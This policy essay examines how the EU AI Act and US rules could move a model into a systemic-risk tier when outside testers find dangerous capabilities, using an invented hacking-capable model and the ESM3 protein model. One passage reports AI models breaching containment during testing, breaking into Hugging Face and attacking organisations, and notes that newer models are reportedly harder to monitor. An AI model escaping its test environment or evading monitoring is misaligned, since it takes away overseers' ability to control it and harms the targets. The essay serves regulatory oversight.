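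Delay could also change the result, because the upper tier is for models that match the most advanced ones. METR found that the length of task the best models can manage was doubling every four months. If that continues, it will more than triple in 31 weeks. By the time the Commission was ready to decide, the leading models might solve 85 of the exercises, and Larch's 62 would no longer match them. The Commission could avoid this by comparing Larch with the models on the market on the date of the alert, but the Act doesn't specify a date for the comparison.

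### What happens after designation?

Article 52 has no transition period, so the upper-tier duties seem to apply as soon as the Commission's designation decision takes effect. A developer can prepare months before its model crosses the compute threshold, but may have little warning of a designation.

The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A company that builds a product on Larch should be able to see from the list that the model has changed tier. Article 52(6) doesn't require the Commission to publish its reasons or the test results, so the company might not learn which capability led to the change.

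The developer can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the decision. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If the leading models had become far more capable than Larch by then, that would probably count. A complaint that the panel member's test was flawed probably would not, because the flaw already existed when the Commission decided. The developer would have to take that complaint to the EU's courts, normally within two months of learning of the decision.

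The Commission must take a reassessment request into account, but it doesn't have to reassess the model. If it reassesses Larch and keeps it in the upper tier, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52(5) covers only models designated under Article 52(4), so a developer whose model entered the tier because the developer failed to notify the Commission doesn't seem to have the right to request reassessment.

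### What can the Commission do in the meantime?

Until the Commission designates Larch, its developer has only the lower-tier duties and can keep selling the model. In urgent cases, the Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. Article 5(3) requires a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It also requires a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the provider has broken the law.

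That second condition is hard to meet in Larch's case, because having a dangerous capability doesn't break the law. The Commission would probably have to argue that the developer had failed to notify it of Larch's capabilities. Article 52(1) starts the two-week deadline when the model meets the capability condition, so a developer could arguably miss the deadline because its test was too weak to show that the model qualified. The developer might also object that interim measures appear in the implementing regulation but not in the Act's list of powers. No court appears to have ruled on either argument.

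The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measures from a provider, where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the duties that apply to all providers of general-purpose models;
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

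Requests under Article 93 are stronger than the word suggests, because the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The Commission must evaluate Larch before it can demand a filter against hacking requests, but Article 93 doesn't expressly require an evaluation before the far more drastic step of withdrawal. If the Commission did demand withdrawal, a court would probably expect it to show that a milder measure would not be enough. Withdrawal would do little good if the developer had already published Larch's weights.

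A provider of a systemic-risk model can instead offer commitments during a structured dialogue with the AI Office. The Commission can make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this with EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. The Commission can't use this procedure for Larch before designating it, because the provision covers only systemic-risk models.

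Commitments depend on how well someone has tested the model. If Larch's developer promised safeguards for a model that solves 30 exercises, they might be inadequate for one that solves 62. Under the July regulation, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if its decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. A weak test seems to make the information incomplete even if the developer was honest.

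The Commission has five years to fine a provider, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Each information request or other investigative step restarts this period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The regulation doesn't provide the same right before a designation, though general EU law would probably require the Commission to hear the provider in some form.

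### What if someone modifies the model?

Developers often keep training their models after release. Suppose Larch's developer does this after the designation and calls the result Larch 2. Article 52 doesn't specify whether the designation carries over to Larch 2. If Larch 2 counts as a new model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, the Commission might have to repeat the designation process. It could prevent this by stating in the original decision that the designation also covers later versions.

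Technology's Legal Edge reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, a smaller or more efficient variant of a general-purpose model still counts as a general-purpose model, so the Act's rules for those models still apply to it. This determines only whether the variant falls under the lower-tier duties. If the original model was designated, there could still be a dispute about whether the smaller variant belongs in the upper tier.

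Modifying a model can also move it into the upper tier without a Commission decision. If Larch's developer used another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to improve the model after release, total training compute would be 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold. Article 51(2) refers to "cumulative" training compute and sets no cutoff at release, although Recital 111 mentions only work done before deployment. Under the wording of the article, which is the binding text, the developer would have two weeks to notify the Commission.

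Modifications by other companies are harder to deal with. Suppose a security company uses 9 × 10²¹ FLOP to train Larch further, and the new version solves 85 exercises. The company would normally become a provider only if it used a third of Larch's original compute, and it used far less. Larch's developer didn't make the change, so it isn't clear who would owe the upper-tier duties for the new version.

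The Commission could respond by designating the original Larch. Capability elicitation includes further training within a realistic attacker's means, and this training cost a thousandth of what Larch did. The result of 85 is therefore also evidence about the original model, unless the training data taught the modified model skills that a realistic attacker could not have supplied.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied an alternative to the compute rule: judging a modification by how much it changes the model's behaviour. This makes sense for narrow skills, where a small amount of training can have a large effect. A regulator would have to test both versions with the same elicitation, because a weak test of either would distort the difference. It would also have to look at dangerous tasks separately, because Larch's average on general benchmarks might rise by one point while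 its hacking score rose by 23 points.

Testing every modified model this way would cost far too much because companies and hobbyists produce so many. Compute could remain the usual test of who counts as a provider, with an exception for modifications that target a dangerous skill or noticeably improve one.

### How can the Commission change the tiers themselves?

The Commission can use a delegated act to change the criteria for all models. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU normally have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.

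Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for instance when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. If the Commission lowered the compute threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Larch would enter the upper tier without anyone testing it. So would every other general-purpose model between the old and new thresholds, including many that can barely hack.

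Adding a hacking benchmark would be more precise. Larch's developer would have known it had to run the test and might have found the 62 itself. The delegated act would also need to specify the tools and the number of attempts, because otherwise the developer could run the new benchmark as badly as it ran the old one.

Article 52(4) lets the Commission specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII, which it uses to designate individual models. It could, for example, add that a model's evaluation should include further training and a realistic number of attempts. Unlike the power over thresholds, this one is optional.

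Neither power lets the Commission change the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. The Commission could add a hacking benchmark to help make that comparison, but it would probably need new legislation to put every model that can break into a defended network in the upper tier, regardless of what other models can do. The Commission has so far been slow to use even its existing powers, as the unchanged compute threshold shows.

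### What has the Commission done so far?

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members serve two-year terms and have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Those listed in the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the proposal for a capability index; Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the proposed levels of audit assurance; and Maksym Andriushchenko, who co-wrote the AgentHarm benchmark. The panel therefore has members who know how to recognise weak elicitation, although they would do this work in addition to their other jobs.

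The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their upper-tier duties, according to Mätzler. The AI Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

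On 9 October the AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

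When the panel first met in person on 23 November, it was still working out the scope of its first projects on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, so an alert at that stage would have been surprising. The Commission's accounts of the panel's work don't mention one, and neither does the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), about a meeting five days earlier at which the panel's chair spoke. The panel may still have sent one, because the rules on its transparency don't expressly require anyone to publish alerts.

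Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. In *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether it applies to models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers disagree about its reach. The Act exempts research, and both companies' models were being tested at the time. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

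These investigations would examine whether the companies had met their duties. The companies' leading models are almost certainly in the upper tier already because of their training compute, so the cases are unlikely to show how the Commission would treat a model like Larch. They could still show how well the Commission can check a provider's tests. In an open letter described in Uuk's newsletter, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results.

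## How could an outside expert's finding change a model's tier?

An independent expert who finds a dangerous capability can write to the authorities, publish the finding, or persuade someone with official standing to raise it. Neither the EU nor the United States has a procedure that requires the regulator to decide on an expert's request to reclassify a model.

### What can an outsider do today?

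Suppose a university researcher with no official role gets a score of 62 out of 100 from Larch, the invented model from the hacking example. The EU has several complaint forms, but none covers Larch's tier. Any person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but it covers AI systems and excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which contain most of the duties of GPAI providers. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that the tool mainly covers systems from the same company or group as the underlying model. The researcher could therefore complain about a chatbot that Larch's developer had built on Larch, but not about Larch itself.

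The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports, including anonymous ones, about GPAI providers, but only from people with a professional connection to the provider. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. An external evaluator hired by the developer might count as a contractor, but the university researcher wouldn't.

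An outside expert's best route is probably to send the evidence to a member of the scientific panel who knows the subject and could start a qualified alert. The panel may also hold a hearing with stakeholders if at least three members ask for one, but the European Commission must publish the names of those who took part and the hearing's conclusions, so a hearing would be a poor place to demonstrate a cyberattack. The expert has no right to a hearing or to a reply from the panel.

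The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone who writes to the Commission the right to an answer, but an acknowledgement is enough. The Commission can choose whether to designate a model on its own initiative, so a court is unlikely to order a designation at an outsider's request.

In the United States, the executive order lets only a model's developer ask whether the model is a covered frontier model. An outside researcher can write to CAISI, the government's testing centre, but CAISI doesn't have to reply. California's SB 53 comes a little closer to giving outsiders a formal route, since it requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. The law defines these by events such as injuries or a model deceiving its developer, so a high test score alone wouldn't normally qualify. It also wouldn't change the model's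 tier, because California's tiers don't depend on test scores.

### The downstream provider's right to complain

Article 89(2) of the AI Act gives a formal right of complaint to downstream providers, which are companies that build AI systems on a GPAI model. Suppose the company that discovers the 62 sells security software built on Larch. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks the company to identify itself, explain why it qualifies, and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement. The Commission promises to examine the complaint and to tell the company if it is ineligible or outside the AI Office's remit. It doesn't promise a decision on the substance or set a deadline.

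The Commission's channel also covers only Articles 53 to 55, whereas the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, allows a complaint to allege an infringement of "this Regulation", meaning the whole Act. The duty to notify the Commission of high-impact capabilities is in Article 52, so the complaint most relevant to Larch's tier falls outside the channel even though the Act allows it.

The security company may be able to get around this by using Article 53, which requires a provider to give downstream companies the information they need to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. The company could argue that documentation based on a score of 30 doesn't meet this requirement for a model that can solve 62. This complaint would fit the channel, and once the AI Office had the evidence, the Commission could consider designating the model on its own initiative.

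Many companies would hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on. Uuk warned in April 2026 that a provider could retaliate with worse access, higher prices or termination, and asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default. The Commission promises confidential handling, but under its July 2026 regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for proceedings agrees that the provider under investigation may see them under the rules on access to the file. Larch's developer might also guess who had complained, especially if few companies use Larch for security work.

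If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the European Commission must let the company that complained give its views before closing them. This requirement doesn't apply if the Commission never opens proceedings. Uuk also proposed a formal way for independent researchers and civil-society groups to submit evidence, as interested third parties can in EU competition cases, but the final rule on closing proceedings gives a hearing only to the downstream complainant.

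### A test case: the protein model ESM3

In May 2026, outside researchers published the kind of argument that a petition might contain. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) argues that the EU's upper-tier duties should apply to ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 predicts the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The 7-billion and 98-billion-parameter versions run on the developer's servers behind safety filters.

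Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge from ESM3's documentation that the model could make four of them easier. They cite earlier work showing that easing several steps can raise the chance of completing the whole chain. For example, if an attacker's chance of success at each of those four steps rose from 50% to 75%, and the steps were independent, the chance of completing all seven would rise about fivefold (1.5⁴). But if one of the other three steps remained almost impossible, the overall chance would still be tiny.

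Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that these judgments are subjective, and they ran no experiments. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. An experiment could make a stronger case by comparing what people achieve with and without ESM3 on harmless tasks that need the same skills.

The legal argument must first address whether ESM3 is a GPAI model, because only GPAI models can enter the upper tier. Recital 98 of the Act supports Qureshi and colleagues, since it treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to fill gaps in the data itself), as displaying significant generality. The Commission's guidelines weigh against their argument. Under them, a GPAI model normally has used more than 10²³ FLOP in training and can generate language, or images or video from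 text. The guidelines also exclude models built specifically for modelling physical systems.

*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) suggests two ways to bring biological AI models under the law. The guidelines don't specify human language, so the European Commission could count protein sequences as a language. It could also use the guidelines' exception for models that fail the usual test but still show significant generality. The Commission calls the test "not an absolute rule".

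Treating protein sequences as language seems strained, because the guidelines single out language as a means of communicating, storing knowledge and reasoning. The exception is more plausible, since ESM3 can do many things with proteins. But if variety within one field were enough, a chess model that could play, annotate games and compose puzzles might be general-purpose too. The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII doesn't show that a protein model is general-purpose, because the annex lists criteria for models that already are, and such a model could handle biological sequences as well as text.

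There is also a problem with the compute figure. Qureshi and colleagues credit the smallest version of ESM3 with 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas the developer's announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, attributes a figure of over 10²⁴ to the version with 98 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, training the smallest version once on its 771 billion tokens would take

6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (7.71 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

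The small model would need more than 15 passes through the data to reach even 10²³ FLOP. The paper therefore seems to combine the large model's compute with the small model's availability. The small model, which anyone can download, probably fails both parts of the Commission's usual test.

The downloadable version may also be less capable than its documentation suggests. According to Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developer removed virus-related data from the training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. A tester would need to find out how much this reduced the dangerous capability and whether a realistic attacker could restore it.

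Even if ESM3 were general-purpose, the Commission would still have to find it equivalent to the most advanced GPAI models. Excelling at one dangerous skill may not be enough for that.

Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They still call designation the "easiest short-term remedy", preferably alongside revised guidelines. Designation would be quick, but the developer could cite the Commission's own guidelines to challenge it in court. They also suggest amending the Act so that designation no longer depends on a model being general-purpose, and using export controls or biotechnology law. The amendment would address the problem most directly, because specialised models can also be dangerous.

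Hopkins prefers general guidance to decisions on individual models, partly because case-by-case decisions miss models that nobody brings to the AI Office. A right to petition would reduce that problem, but it couldn't extend the law to models it doesn't cover.

### How do other fields act on late evidence?

Regulators of drugs, medical devices and chemicals also have to reclassify products when new evidence appears. Software companies deal less formally with flaws that outsiders find.

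| Procedure | Who may start it | Evidence needed | Interim effect | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency drug scheduling (US) | The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA); outsiders may petition for ordinary scheduling | An imminent hazard to public safety, shown by patterns of abuse and risks to health | The strictest controls for two years, with a possible third | At least 30 days' notice before the order; no fixed deadline for answering an outsider's petition | No direct court review, but a defendant can challenge the order when prosecuted |
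| Medical device reclassification (US) | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or any interested person | New information supported by valid scientific evidence | None; the device keeps its class | 180 days to deny a petition or announce a proposed change | Courts can review the final decision |
| Substances of very high concern (EU, REACH law) | A member state, or the EU's chemicals agency at the Commission's request | A dossier showing, for instance, that the substance causes cancer | None before listing; some information duties start at once afterwards | About 135 days if comments arrive and the member states then agree unanimously | The EU's General Court, normally within two months |
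| Coordinated disclosure of software flaws | Anyone | Enough detail to reproduce the flaw | None in law; the details stay private | Often 45 or 90 days before publication | No formal appeal; the company can dispute the public record |

Emergency scheduling shows how a regulator can act before finishing its investigation, because the order expires unless the government extends it or makes it permanent. The order can also cover variants. In 2018 the DEA temporarily controlled fentanyl-related substances as a class, because manufacturers kept changing the molecule slightly to escape existing controls. If a designation covered Larch but not Larch 2, the developer could use the same tactic. But the DEA usually has evidence of seizures, overdoses or deaths, whereas an AI tier should take effect before anyone has been hurt. Emergency scheduling also applies to drugs without an approved medical use,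 while Larch may have thousands of legitimate customers.

The FDA's procedure is the closest to a petition for reclassifying a model. Outsiders can use it, and its standard of evidence excludes unsupported opinions and isolated case reports. But it can be slow. In September 2011, the FDA's advisers recommended moving surgical mesh for a type of pelvic repair into the highest-risk class, and the FDA did so in January 2016. A model like Larch would be long obsolete after a delay of more than four years. Another difference is that the FDA classifies types of device, which usually change slowly, while each AI model needs its own decision.

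REACH resembles a capability tier because it can list a substance for its inherent properties, without first estimating how much harm each use will cause. But it gives outsiders less power, because a scientist can comment on a proposed listing but must persuade a member state or the Commission to start one. The university researcher must similarly persuade a member of the scientific panel. REACH also differs because a substance keeps the same properties for decades, whereas a model's attainable score can rise with better tools.

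Coordinated disclosure is the fastest and most open of the four, and the prospect of publication gives a company a good reason to act. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, and Google's Project Zero allows 90 days. These deadlines work because the company can usually release a fix before attackers learn the details. But an AI developer usually can't remove a model's hacking ability without making it worse at ordinary programming. The developer also has a reason to deny the finding, because accepting it would bring heavier duties.

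### Reporting flaws without losing access

AI flaw reports don't reach everyone who needs them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used different definitions. Researchers who found a flaw affecting several companies often had to fill in a separate form for each.

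Longpre and others proposed standard reports and a central coordinator in 2025. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a coordinator could route reports by tag. An agency that subscribed to a cybersecurity tag, for example, would automatically receive a report about Larch's hacking ability.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues then built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. A reporter has to fill in only six fields and can send the result to several developers, security agencies and databases at once, but the tool doesn't prepare filings for regulators such as the AI Office. It also defines a flaw as something that allows a policy violation, so a high score on hacking exercises may not count. A report meant to change a model's tier would need extra fields for the prompts, tools, number of attempts, cost and relevant threshold.

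Testers also risk losing their access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, and that some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Anyone testing Larch for dangerous hacking ability would look much like an attacker to its developer's monitoring software.

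Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues propose two protections for researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed disclosure rules. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue them. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts, for example by letting universities or non-profits vouch for researchers, or by giving suspended researchers a clear way to appeal. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protections. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of seven leading developers offered them comprehensively.

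In January 2026 the security company HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. CyberScoop reports that it is meant to extend to AI the earlier protections for security researchers, including a US Justice Department policy. HackerOne's *Safe harbor* describes such a provision as one organisation's statement that it will not take legal action. It doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies, and a developer with something to hide doesn't have to adopt it.

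A right to petition should therefore include legal protection for the tests that support a petition. The law could forbid developers from suing or suspending testers who follow set rules, such as using isolated networks and not attacking real targets. Isolation matters because even well-meaning testers can do harm, as UK AISI's July 2026 incident showed.

### What would a formal petition process look like?

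The process below is a synthesis of these procedures and proposals. No government has adopted it, and the time limits are suggestions.

1. Anyone may file a petition if they include a test that another expert could repeat. An argument from documentation alone, like the one about ESM3, would not be enough.
2. The petition goes to the regulator through a secure, confidential channel. It identifies the model version, gives the full set-up and the failed runs, and discloses the petitioner's financial interests. The developer doesn't learn who filed it unless the regulator gives reasons for disclosure.
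3. Officials accept or reject the petition within two weeks and explain their decision to the petitioner.
4. A tester with no ties to either side tries to reproduce the result within 30 business days, using fresh exercises. The developer must provide access, and an unjustified refusal counts as evidence for the higher tier.
5. If the result holds up, the model enters a provisional upper tier. The developer must secure the weights and may not publish them, but the more expensive paperwork can wait.
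6. The developer receives the evidence it needs to respond and has at least 21 days to reply.
7. The regulator decides within 90 days of the start of the provisional tier. It publishes its reasons, the score and a safe description of the set-up.
8. The developer and the petitioner may both appeal, on technical points to an independent panel and on legal points to a court. The provisional duties continue during the appeal.
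9. After six months, the developer may ask to return to the lower tier if it has new evidence, including evidence that the original test was flawed. An independent tester checks that evidence too.

Larch would have provisional duties after about 8 weeks and a decision after about 21, not counting appeals. In the earlier example of a qualified alert, designation came 27 weeks after the panel member finished testing.

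A retest with more fresh exercises is less likely to misclassify the model. Suppose the threshold is 50% and Larch could solve 46% of all possible exercises with the petitioner's set-up. A retest with 100 exercises would wrongly put it at or above the threshold about 24% of the time, compared with about 6% for a retest with 400. If Larch could solve 62%, either retest would almost certainly confirm that it was above the threshold.

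The AI Office could open a filing channel and set itself deadlines without a new law. The provisional tier would probably need legislation, because the Act's upper-tier duties begin only when a model qualifies or the Commission designates it. In the United States, agencies could accept petitions voluntarily, but Congress would have to pass a law to require them to respond and to make the resulting duties binding.

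### Would the process be abused, or come too late?

A developer's competitors could file petitions to delay its product. Their motive doesn't make their evidence false, and they have the skill and money to find capabilities that a university would miss. A petition alone should therefore have no effect on the developer, and an independent tester should repeat the result before any duties apply. The regulator could also combine similar petitions and fine anyone who knowingly submits false results.

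Weak petitions could still overwhelm the regulator. Suppose it receives 100 petitions a year, each takes one person-day to screen, and a full retest takes 40 person-days. Retesting for every petition would take 4,000 person-days, or about 18 full-time staff. If only 20 petitions passed screening, screening and retesting would take 900 person-days, or about four staff. A filing fee would reduce the number further, but it should apply only to companies because it would discourage the academics the process is meant to help.

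Small developers would find it harder than large ones to answer a petition. The regulator should pay for the retest and let a small developer reply by giving access to its model and records instead of commissioning its own study. Most small developers would never face a petition that got this far, because their models are far below any dangerous threshold. If a retest did show that one of their models had crossed a threshold, the company's size would be a reason to help it comply, but not to leave the model in the lower tier.

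Petitions would also contain dangerous information, such as working attacks or prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, and FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports. A regulator would have to keep the evidence for appeals, so it should hold the most dangerous parts offline and show them only to people who need them. The petitioner should be free to publish the score and a general description once the regulator decides or misses its deadline, so that a slow regulator can't keep a finding secret indefinitely. The working attack should stay confidential for as long as publishing it would help attackers more than defenders.

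Open-weight models are the hardest case. If an expert discovered a serious danger in the downloadable version of ESM3, moving the model to a higher tier wouldn't remove the copies people already had. Reclassification could still require the developer to stop distributing the model, assess the danger and treat later versions more carefully. The developer has released more open-weight protein models since ESM3, according to Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*. Reclassification would also warn defenders, who could prepare for attacks that use the model.

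Open weights make the evidence easier to obtain and check. An outsider can retrain the model without permission or the risk of losing an account, and can give the regulator exactly the same file. Petitions would therefore probably expose more capabilities in open models than in closed ones, even if closed models were equally dangerous. To correct for this, the regulator would need to give independent testers similar access to closed models. For open models, independent testers should try to draw out dangerous capabilities before the developer publishes the weights, while a higher tier can still prevent release.
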